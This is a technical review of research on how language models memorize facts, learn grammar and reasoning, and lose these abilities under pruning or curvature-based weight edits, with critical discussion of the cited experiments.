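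Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take more capacity to memorize. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and they made the equal-share comparison only at the smallest budget. They also labeled text by its source, which works better for code than for knowledge because facts appear in all kinds of documents. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because much of predicting code is getting the syntax and names right.

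Even so, the result shows a conflict that doesn't depend on a shortage of parameters. Computing power used for a larger model can't be used to train on more text, and the best balance between the two is different for facts and code. Developers settle this conflict, often unintentionally, when they choose which text to test on. That choice shifted the optimal model size by more than 30% at the smallest computing budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest.

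### Storage and computation pulled apart

Adding parameters to an ordinary model also increases the computation it performs on each token, so when a larger model does better, it's unclear whether the parameters or the computation helped. Mixture-of-experts models separate the two, because they can add experts without using more of them for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared these models with "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

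The first test was to memorize a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The size of the largest phone book a model could recite with 90% accuracy depended on the model's total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The second test was to find the shortest path between two points in an unseen graph of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

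Jelassi and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks with one layer. To tell whether two points in a graph are connected through a third, the network must combine information about both points' connections in the list of numbers that represents a single token. If that list is too short, some of the information is lost before it reaches any expert, and adding experts can't recover it. A model with K experts of width m has roughly K × m² parameters, so a dense model with the same total can be √K times wider, or eight times wider if there are 64 experts.

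Memorizing arbitrary labels requires a total number of parameters proportional to the number of examples, by the counting argument, in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. But a mixture-of-experts model needs far fewer active parameters, because it can send each example to the expert that stores it.

When Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of real text, they found much the same division. Mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total number of parameters scored about equally on questions of world knowledge, but the mixture-of-experts models scored lower on commonsense and mathematics tests. The dense models did much more computation per token, so this doesn't show that storing more facts made the mixture-of-experts models worse at reasoning. However, beyond 159 million parameters, the mixture-of-experts models had a larger gap than the dense models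 between their scores on mathematics problems seen in training and on new ones, which hints at such harm.

Looped models allow the opposite experiment, which increases computation without adding parameters. A looped model sends its activations through the same stack of layers several times before it predicts a token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports tests of such models on the invented biographies. The models had 1 million to 40 million parameters and were trained on each fact 1,000 times. Those that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that ran them once.

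The results were very different on a task that requires little knowledge but many steps. The model reads a nested expression, such as one that stands for a × b + c, and must give its remainder when divided by 23 without writing intermediate results. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

| Separate layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
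|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

A model that runs three layers four times performs as many layer computations as a model with 12 separate layers. It has only a quarter of the layer parameters, yet it did far better on the longest expressions. But six layers run twice did slightly worse than 12 separate layers on the shorter expressions. The researchers conjecture that reusing layers helps because nested arithmetic repeats the same procedure, which a looped model has to learn only once. A model with separate layers may have to learn it again at each depth.

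Looping also helped models combine stored facts. On questions that chain three facts together, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's friend, looped models needed fewer distinct training questions than a model that ran the same six layers once. These questions require depth because each lookup has to finish before the next can begin. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) had found that the number of layers needed rises with the number of facts in the chain. Compared with two-fact questions, its 12-layer models needed five times as much data for three facts and twenty times as much for four.

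The looped-model researchers later trained models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and these matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because other developers had trained the comparison models on different data. But consistent with those tests, additional passes helped more on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in subjects that depend on reasoning than in those that depend on knowledge.

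The results of the two kinds of experiment are consistent. Adding parameters without computation mostly improved storage, while running more computation with the same parameters improved only the use of what was stored. This exposes a weakness in Li's formula, which assigns procedures a certain number of parameters. The same three layers were nearly useless for long expressions when run once and very good when run four times, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model can carry out a procedure.

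### Facts in a lookup table

If reasoning depends on computation, recalling facts might hinder it by using up some of that computation. An ordinary network has no built-in way to look something up. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's internal representation of "Wales" stands for a country in the first few layers, then for a royal title, and only at the sixth layer for Diana herself.

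Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a module called Engram to do this work with a table. At each token it goes through the following steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Wales", assuming one token per word, these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
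3. It converts each short sequence into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed calculation that scatters its inputs over the available rows. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so some must share. The module therefore uses eight different hash functions with eight separate tables for each sequence length, which makes it unlikely that two sequences will share a row in all of them.
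4. It reads the 16 selected rows, each a list of numbers learned in training, and joins them together.
5. It compares the result with the network's current activations, which reflect the wider context, and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. If the retrieved entry doesn't fit the context, this number is close to 0.
6. It blends the result with those of nearby earlier tokens and adds it to the activations, and the layer continues as usual.

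The model reads the same number of rows however large the table is, so a larger table adds parameters but almost no computation. If the total number of parameters is fixed, however, a larger table leaves fewer for experts. Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameter counts constant and varied how the inactive parameters were divided between the table and experts. Loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best division. A model with about 60% of the inactive parameters in the table did about as well as one with no table. Beyond that, having fewer experts hurt more than the table helped.

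They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 experts per layer and a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Content | Experts only | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
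| GSM8K | School mathematics | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Reasoning gained at least as much as knowledge. Cheng and colleagues note this using MMLU as a knowledge test, but the contrast is sharper on the two tests of plain recall, which improved least of all. This suggests that Engram does not mainly store facts as an entity, an attribute and a value. A key of two or three tokens can identify a name or a set phrase, but the relevant words in a question about Marie Curie's birthplace usually span a longer stretch of text.

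Cheng and colleagues propose that the table frees the early layers from piecing together names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. Their evidence is that activations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resemble those at about layer 12 of the model without it. Similar activations don't prove that the freed layers do the additional reasoning, but the explanation agrees with the results on looping, where the gains also came from depth.

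A model can also leave facts outside its parameters. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare learning facts "in weights" with learning to look them up in a database. The counting argument implies that the parameters needed to learn facts in weights grow in proportion to the number of facts. The paper proves that a network with at most eight layers can look up any number of facts. The network recognizes which attribute the question is about, writes the beginning of a database query, copies the name from the question, and copies the database's reply into its answer. The number of parameters it needs depends on the number of attributes, not the number of names or values.

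The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it, so Houliston and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies with four attributes each. To recall 95% of the facts from its weights, a model needed about 8 more parameters per fact, or about 1 bit per parameter given the number of possible values. When models could query a database, the number of parameters they needed levelled off at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models mostly memorized the answers despite having the database, and they did badly when the researchers replaced it with a new one. With more, they learned to write queries that also worked on new databases.

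Here a large number of facts made the model more likely to learn a rule, whereas adding capitals to arithmetic had the opposite effect in Barron and White's experiment. This is probably because a query rule lets the model look up facts it would otherwise have to memorize, while no rule of arithmetic helps with capitals. Unlike Engram's table, a database also needs no model parameters for its entries and no training to fill them. But the model has to write a query and wait for the reply each time it needs a fact.

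### What the competition is over

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned released models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 invented facts. To check what else changed, they used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. Models that stored the facts in their weights got worse at it, especially the small models and those with the most facts to learn. Models that instead learned to query a database kept almost all of their ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

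The researchers attribute the damage to limited capacity and to interference between old and new learning. Interference is the more likely cause because the new facts need so little capacity. An average fact in this dataset carries 7.8 bits, so 50,000 of them amount to 390,000 bits, which would fill about 195,000 parameters at 2 bits each. That is less than 0.15% of even the smallest model. A full model would have had to lose very little other information to store them, but training only on invented facts could shift parameters throughout the network, including those that other abilities depend on.

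If two tasks compete for space, a small model should be able to do either one alone but not both, and a larger model should be able to do both. The only clear example in these experiments is Barron and White's model with 5,260 parameters. It recited every capital when trained on capitals alone, but only 88% when trained on capitals and arithmetic together, while the larger models lost nothing. Even there, the capitals were probably competing with memorized arithmetic answers rather than a learned rule. When trained on arithmetic alone, the model briefly solved a couple of the additions held back from training but soon got them wrong again, and in joint training it solved none.

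For large models, the evidence is better for competition over training than for competition over space. The mixture of text and the division of computing power between parameters and tokens both change what a model learns at a given budget, and the results with Engram suggest that recall and reasoning also compete for layers. Competition for space remains possible, because facts take up parameters in proportion to their number and large models see far more text than they can store. Testing for it would require taking models close to their capacity, keeping the amount of training on reasoning constant and varying only the number of facts, which none of these experiments did.

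## The order in which language, facts and reasoning are learned

The experiments on competition mostly tested models after training. Researchers can also save copies of a model while it trains, or train similar models on different amounts of text, and test each for grammar, facts and reasoning. The resulting learning curves show when each ability appears. They also provide evidence about linguistic structure, which the experiments with facts and rules did not test.

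### How much text grammar takes

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa learns to fill in words hidden at random places in a passage, rather than to predict the next word. Twelve versions trained on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The released version, RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion. A human learner takes in roughly 10 million to 100 million words.

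Zhang and colleagues tested these models in four ways, starting with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. One probe had to identify a word's part of speech, for example, and another had to decide whether two phrases referred to the same thing. A probe can sometimes solve part of its task without help from the model, so the researchers ran the same probes on networks with random parameters and measured the improvement over this baseline. They also counted the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. This total is small only if a simple probe gets most labels right, so it reflects how easy the information is to read.

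The third test, BLiMP, needs no probe. It contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and a model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on five of the language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE, which include judging whether one statement follows from another.

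| Test | Where most of the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Probes for syntax | 90% by about 10 million words |
| All ten probes together | 90% by 20 million words |
| Sentence pairs, agreement | Nearly all between 1 million and 10 million words |
| Sentence pairs, question words such as "which" | 90% between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Probe for commonsense | Almost all between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
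| SuperGLUE | Fastest above 1 billion words on most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

The percentages for the probes are relative to the best model tested, so a flat curve does not mean the models had mastered a task. None of the models learned the pairs that test words of quantity, such as "Nobody ate more than two cookies" against "Nobody ate at least two cookies". But the overall BLiMP scores, which are not relative, follow the same pattern. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points.

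The finding on commonsense is less secure. It rests on a single probe for identifying what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry." Zhang and colleagues describe the probe's results as noisy, and the version that counts bits failed to learn the task at all. Results on SuperGLUE are consistent with the finding, though its tasks draw on many kinds of knowledge at once.

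### One model at 62 stages

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained a single model, RoBERTa-base, on 46 billion tokens, going through the text almost three times and saving about 62 copies along the way. They tested each copy's knowledge of language with linguistic probes and BLiMP, its knowledge of facts with the fill-in-the-gap test from Petroni and colleagues (2019), and its commonsense and reasoning with further tests. In one reasoning test, the model was given the ages of three people and had to choose whether the first, second or third was the oldest.

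On the linguistic probes, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most of the factual and commonsense tests, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on some facts it hardly improved. Its scores on the reasoning tests followed no common pattern. It never did better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects. On questions about whether something is always or never true, it scored best before training began. Its score on negation rose, fell and rose again. It improved at naming the category that two things share, and slightly at comparing ages. When Liu and colleagues changed the training text, the order of learning stayed much the same.

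The first 20% of this training run is about 25 billion tokens, far more than Zhang and colleagues' 100 million words, but the two figures measure different things. Zhang and colleagues varied how much text was available to a model, which can go over a small amount of text many times. Liu and colleagues varied how long one model had trained, on text that was still new to it at that stage.

Results from later models have overturned the conclusion that pretraining leaves reasoning largely unlearned. Cheng and colleagues' models solved about 60% of school mathematics problems after pretraining. RoBERTa-base is far smaller, with about 125 million parameters, and a fill-in test doesn't let it write out intermediate steps. It may also have seen too few suitable examples in training, since other small models learned to chain facts together when they had enough examples. All of these results come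 from models that had finished training, so they don't show whether models still learn reasoning last.

### One fact, ten exposures

An average over thousands of questions doesn't show what happens to any single fact. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) follows individual facts in OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training text and copies saved during training. The researchers took copies that had trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, resumed pretraining, and inserted passages about invented things into the training text. One passage, which describes the government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. Each step adjusts the parameters once, based on 2,048 sequences of text.

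At every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the words "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence from the passage. This probability jumped after the first exposure and peaked within 50 steps, because the training algorithm spreads the effect of each batch over several later adjustments. It then fell as the model trained on other text. Some of the gain remained at step 100, and the second exposure added to it. The probability kept rising and partly falling back until the tenth exposure, and then declined.

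A made-up example shows how this leads to recall. Suppose the correct words start with a probability of 1/1,024. Each exposure doubles that probability, which lowers the penalty by 1 bit, but 0.6 bits of the gain fade before the next exposure, leaving a lasting gain of 0.4 bits. After ten exposures, the probability has risen to 1/64, and the model will probably still give a wrong answer. It takes 23 exposures to reach 1/2. If the exposures were so far apart that the whole bit faded each time, the model would never learn the fact.

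Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures that still allows learning the "learnability threshold", and they suggest it explains why models recall rare facts poorly. They found that the retained share of the gain falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of time, so the share falls as much between 100 and 200 steps after the peak as between 500 and 1,000. They estimated the threshold by extending this line to zero, but they had followed the model for only about 1,100 steps after the last exposure. If the decline flattens later, even very rare facts could have a lasting effect on the model.

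Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached similar levels. Each exposure produced the largest gain on the exact sentence, a somewhat smaller one on a paraphrase of it, and the smallest on a statement that combined several sentences of the passage, though this last gain tended to fade most slowly. Smaller batches made the model forget faster.

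Each exposure raised the probability more in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. But the copies that had trained for longer gained no more from an exposure than the earlier ones. This seems to conflict with *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, which found that models memorize faster as training goes on. One possible explanation is that the speed-up happens early, before Chang and colleagues' first copy.

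### The plateau before recall

There is evidence for such an early change in small models. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 44 million parameters, excluding its embedding table, on invented biographies adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's. They held back some sentence templates for each person and tested the network only on those, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

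The network quickly learned how common each birthplace, university or employer was, which let it predict these details as well as possible without information about particular people. Its score then stopped improving, and it began to recall who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset.

Zucchet and colleagues trace the delay to attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the network has to combine the parts of the name, find what it has stored under that name, and bring the result to the end of the sentence. If attention at the end of the sentence doesn't point to the name, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words, and the network stores little under that name.

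To test this explanation, the researchers saved a network's attention patterns at different stages of training and forced new networks to use them from the start. New networks that used patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained network, probably because at that stage the network attended mostly to the words that identify the attribute ("native of") and little to the name.

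In this case the network learns a procedure for looking up a name before it learns the facts. The procedure works for any name, and without it, exposure to the facts has little effect. Zucchet and colleagues infer that the finished model does not retain facts presented before the end of the plateau. When they shortened the plateau by training on a subset of the people before introducing the rest, the network recalled more facts after the same amount of training.

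This would fit Chang and colleagues' result if OLMo had already acquired its lookup procedure by 170 billion tokens. The smaller OLMo still behaved erratically at that stage, which suggests that smaller models take longer to acquire it. But neither group observed a plateau in a large model trained on ordinary text, where thousands of kinds of fact could each have their own plateau.

Learning language patterns and learning facts also affect each other. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis's *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained tiny networks on sequences whose statistical patterns stood for language. The sequences also contained 100 scattered pairs of tokens, which stood for facts. Making either the facts or the patterns more complex slowed the learning of both. Placing each pair in more varied contexts usually delayed recall, but with too little variety the networks often failed to recall a pair in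 a new context, even after long training.

### Exposures in ordinary text

Researchers can't control how often a fact appears in real text, so they have to count. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled the people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including where the text refers to them with words such as "he" or "the team", and then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the popularity of either.

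How often a fact appeared did not fully explain whether the model learned it. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and compared the facts it had learned and forgotten with the number of relevant passages it had seen between tests. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. It learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, although the adjustments to its parameters were smallest then. Wording may account for some of this. Among the most frequent facts, those that the model got right had a higher share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing whether wording is the cause by replacing pronouns with names.

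Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models got 26% to 33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 encounters, and 79% to 89% for the rest. To describe the rise in between, Christoph and colleagues fitted the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

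where x is the number of encounters and α measures how efficiently a model learns from them. For their best model, α was 0.12. The formula then gives 12% with no encounters, 34% after 10, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. But that model actually answered 85% of the questions about facts with at least 1,024 encounters, so the curve is too low for common facts. The counts are also rough, because Christoph and colleagues counted any sentence that contained both the subject and the object, whether or not it stated the fact.

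The two groups found different benefits from larger models. In Christoph and colleagues' experiment, the larger models did better mainly on rare facts, while in Gottesman and colleagues' they did better on facts with at least 100 passages and hardly at all on rarer ones. The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Christoph and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right with only a slight preference for the correct answer, but Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer themselves. If a larger model gains a little more from each exposure to a fact, as Chang and colleagues found, the benefit for rare facts would show up first in multiple choice.

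Inserting invented facts into ordinary text avoids the problem of counting how often a model has seen a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) inserted 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", into hundreds of short advertisements, blog posts and news items, then tested models with 360 million parameters on four-choice questions. Accuracy started at 34%, rose steeply up to about 300 exposures, and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000, which is also the number the synthetic biographies needed. With ordinary human names instead of invented ones, accuracy ranged only from 60% to 87%, perhaps because the training text also mentioned real people with those names.

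Training in this experiment took 4,600 steps, so a fact with 300 exposures came up about every 15 steps and had little time to fade. In a run of 300,000 steps, the same 300 exposures would be 1,000 steps apart. If forgetting works as Chang and colleagues describe, a large model might need more exposures than Gaber and colleagues' curve suggests, although its size would help it learn more from each one.

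Training on a fact in one language barely improved recall of it in another. In a model trained on English and Arabic, the improvement was only 0.9% as large as from training on the fact in the language tested. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. The figure was no better than zero even when the two "languages" were copies of English that used different token numbers. A multilingual model may therefore have to store the same fact more than once, which would use up capacity.

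### What the order reveals about capacity

Models may learn grammar early because nearly every sentence gives practice in it, rather than because it is easier to learn than facts. If sentences average 20 words, 10 million words contain 500,000 sentences, most with at least one case of agreement. Gaber and colleagues' models learned a fact from at most about 1,000 short texts. Facts may therefore need fewer exposures than grammar does, at least once a model can read the sentences they appear in. Frequency also affects the order in which models learn different parts of grammar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn agreement before the grammar of questions partly because agreement is much more common.

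Models learn most of the grammar tested from 100 million words, so that grammar cannot contain more information than those words do. Training on 300 times as much text barely improves the scores, so what a model learns from the additional text must be mostly something other than that grammar. In Li's formula, the linguistic share should stop growing early, while the factual share can keep growing as long as new facts recur often enough.

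The number of words a model needs to learn grammar doesn't tell us how many parameters grammar uses. If a word carries about 10 bits, 100 million words carry 1 billion bits, which would fill 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. RoBERTa-base has only a quarter of that many, so by this upper limit grammar could fill the whole model. Grammar surely accounts for far less of the information, because sentences differ mostly in subject matter. Even an exact figure would give only the minimum number of parameters, since a network can spread a simple rule over many more than it needs. To measure how many parameters grammar actually uses, researchers have to shrink the network or remove parts of it until the grammar fails.

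## Removing weights to see which abilities fail

Experiments that damage a trained model grew out of attempts to find where a network stores its facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted each feed-forward layer as a memory whose first set of weights holds keys, which respond to particular patterns in the text, and whose second set holds values, which make particular next tokens more probable. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced factual answers to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, and could replace a single fact by changing the weights of one such layer. Later methods such as *CrispEdit* (2026) aim to make many such changes without harming the model's other abilities. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the network stored the fact there.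 Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact to a layer gave little guidance on which layer to edit. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without feed-forward layers also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter.

Researchers remove many weights at once to see which kinds of ability fail first. If rules are more compressible than facts, the network should lose facts first.

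### Recall fails before reading

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources it needs. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how pruning affects a model's ability to recall facts and its ability to learn in context, which means using information or examples in the prompt. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters and did not retrain them afterwards. Their main method, SparseGPT, runs a small sample of text through each layer, then removes some weights and adjusts the rest so that the layer's output changes as little as possible.

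The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | What the model has to do | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Recall the answer | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Recall the answer | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Find the answer in a passage | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Find the answer in a passage | 60% |
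| DissentQA | Give the passage's made-up answer instead of the true one | 70% |
| Linear classification | Infer a rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

DissentQA is the most informative of these tests, because a model that relies on recall will get the answers wrong. Separately trained models of different sizes followed the same pattern. Reducing size by more than 30% hurt recall, while models 60% to 70% smaller could still use the prompt about as well. The result therefore doesn't depend on how SparseGPT chooses weights.

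The pruned models still had to interpret the questions and passages, so the linguistic structure this requires must also have survived the loss of more than half the weights. This evidence about grammar is indirect, because Jin and colleagues did not test grammar separately.

They conclude that "a remarkably small set of weights" is responsible for in-context learning. This conclusion is too strong, because SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, and a different selection of weights might have worked equally well. The thresholds measure how much pruning an ability tolerates, not how many weights the intact model uses for it.

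### Curved and flat directions

SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove by their effect on a layer's output. Merullo and colleagues instead tried to remove the parts of a network that only a few pieces of training text rely on. They looked for these parts using the curvature of the loss (the prediction penalty).

A direction in weight space is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, some upward and some downward. The loss is sharply curved along a direction if a small step that way from the trained weights raises it steeply, and flat if the step barely changes it.

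Earlier studies found sharp curvature for individual memorized passages, because reproducing the exact words depends on precise values of certain weights. But each memorized passage depends on different directions, so those directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. Removing memorized text therefore means removing the flatter directions rather than the most curved ones. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage and 0 for 999,999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The first has an average curvature of 0.001, a thousandth of the second's average of 1.

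Computing the curvature exactly would require a table with as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which makes the following edit possible:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes there.
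2. Find the main patterns among the activations and among the gradients, and the strength of each pattern.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, each of which connects one activation pattern to one gradient pattern. The estimated curvature of a component is λ × μ, where λ is the strength of its gradient pattern and μ that of its activation pattern.
4. Keep the most curved components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and drop the rest.

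The researchers applied this procedure to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. The procedure chooses components without a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used such a list to choose the layers. That choice partly explains the large loss of memorized text, although they measured the loss on held-out passages. The losses in facts and arithmetic are more surprising because the researchers did not choose the layers for their effect on either.

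An image classifier provided a cleaner test because the researchers could control what it had to memorize, by giving 10% of its training images random labels. Before the edit, the classifier repeated the memorized label for 81.6% of these images. Afterward, it did so for 3.5% and named the true category for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this classifier, at least, the flat directions held mostly memorized labels.

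### What the edit removed

The language model's scores fell by different amounts on different kinds of task. Percentages are relative to the original score, and each example gives a score before and after the edit.

| Kind of task | Share kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4 to 81.2 |
| Open-book answers | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article, 76.0 to 72.0 |
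| Closed-book answers | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article, 78.0 to 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5 to 44.7 |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from the training text, 99.9 to 3.4 |

The edit also did some general harm. The model's average prediction loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.26 bits per token, calculated from the perplexities that Merullo and colleagues report. Its score on a test of adjective order, the closest of their benchmarks to a grammar test, fell from 77.2 to 72.8.

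These ranges cover only some of the benchmarks, and the full results are more mixed. The model's score for counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4 to 39.6, and its score for working out whether a series of moves leads back to the start fell from 70.8 to 62.4. Both tasks are among the varied reasoning problems of BBH, but they involve counting, so they may have suffered for the same reason as mathematics. Some of the reasoning abilities that survived were also weak before the edit. On judging whether an argument is valid, the model scored 54.0 before the edit and 52.0 after it, which is 96% of the original score, but guessing would have scored about 50.

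The mathematical damage can be narrow. In one of the paper's examples, the edited model sets up a word problem correctly, does both multiplications, and fails only at the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model write that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and set out the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original correctly gives 260, but the edited model gives 220.

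Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized such sums or may use narrow, specialized directions to calculate them. They cite evidence that models add using many rules of thumb, and other evidence that models use a trigonometric method. A precise general method could look flat if only arithmetic uses it, so the edit can't show whether the intact model recalled the sum or worked it out. Other researchers approach this question by tracing answers back to training documents.

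The example of improved reasoning is much less convincing. The model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False because "not (True)" is False and "and" comes before "or". The original model replaces the "and" with an "or", wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as True, and ends with "True or False", which gives True. The edited model keeps the "and" but applies it last. It makes the same mistake about "False or not (True)" and ends with "True and False", which gives the right answer by accident. Its score on such expressions rose by nearly 5 points, but this example is not evidence that better reasoning produced the gain.

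The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original value. (The relations are ranked only roughly by frequency, and the ranking comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different text.) This fits the flat-directions explanation well, since a rare fact affects the loss on very few passages. It also suggests a risk for *CrispEdit*, which edits models in low-curvature directions to protect other abilities. If rare facts depend on those directions, the edits could damage them unnoticed.

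An edit can suppress a memorized passage without erasing it. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the average length of memorized text they could extract from the edited model rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect such text to resurface with further training. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which describes their work as its closest precedent, adds that the kind of edit it studies is too coarse to delete chosen information.

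### Layers, heads and a single direction

In both the pruning and the curvature experiments, recall failed while some forms of reasoning survived. That could happen even if recall and reasoning used exactly the same weights, as long as recall is more fragile. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one brain injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, while another injury does the reverse. A difference in fragility alone can't easily explain both results.

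Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a result of this kind. They recorded the activity of layers, attention heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during recall and reasoning, and then disabled the parts that were more active in one or the other. (An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.)

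| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right design, but the evidence is limited. The dataset has 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so a loss of 15% is about four or five questions. Some of the reasoning prompts hardly require reasoning. One states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer from memory or copy the answer from the prompt. Others are puzzles about unfamiliar languages such as Chickasaw, which differ from questions about capitals in many ways besides requiring reasoning.

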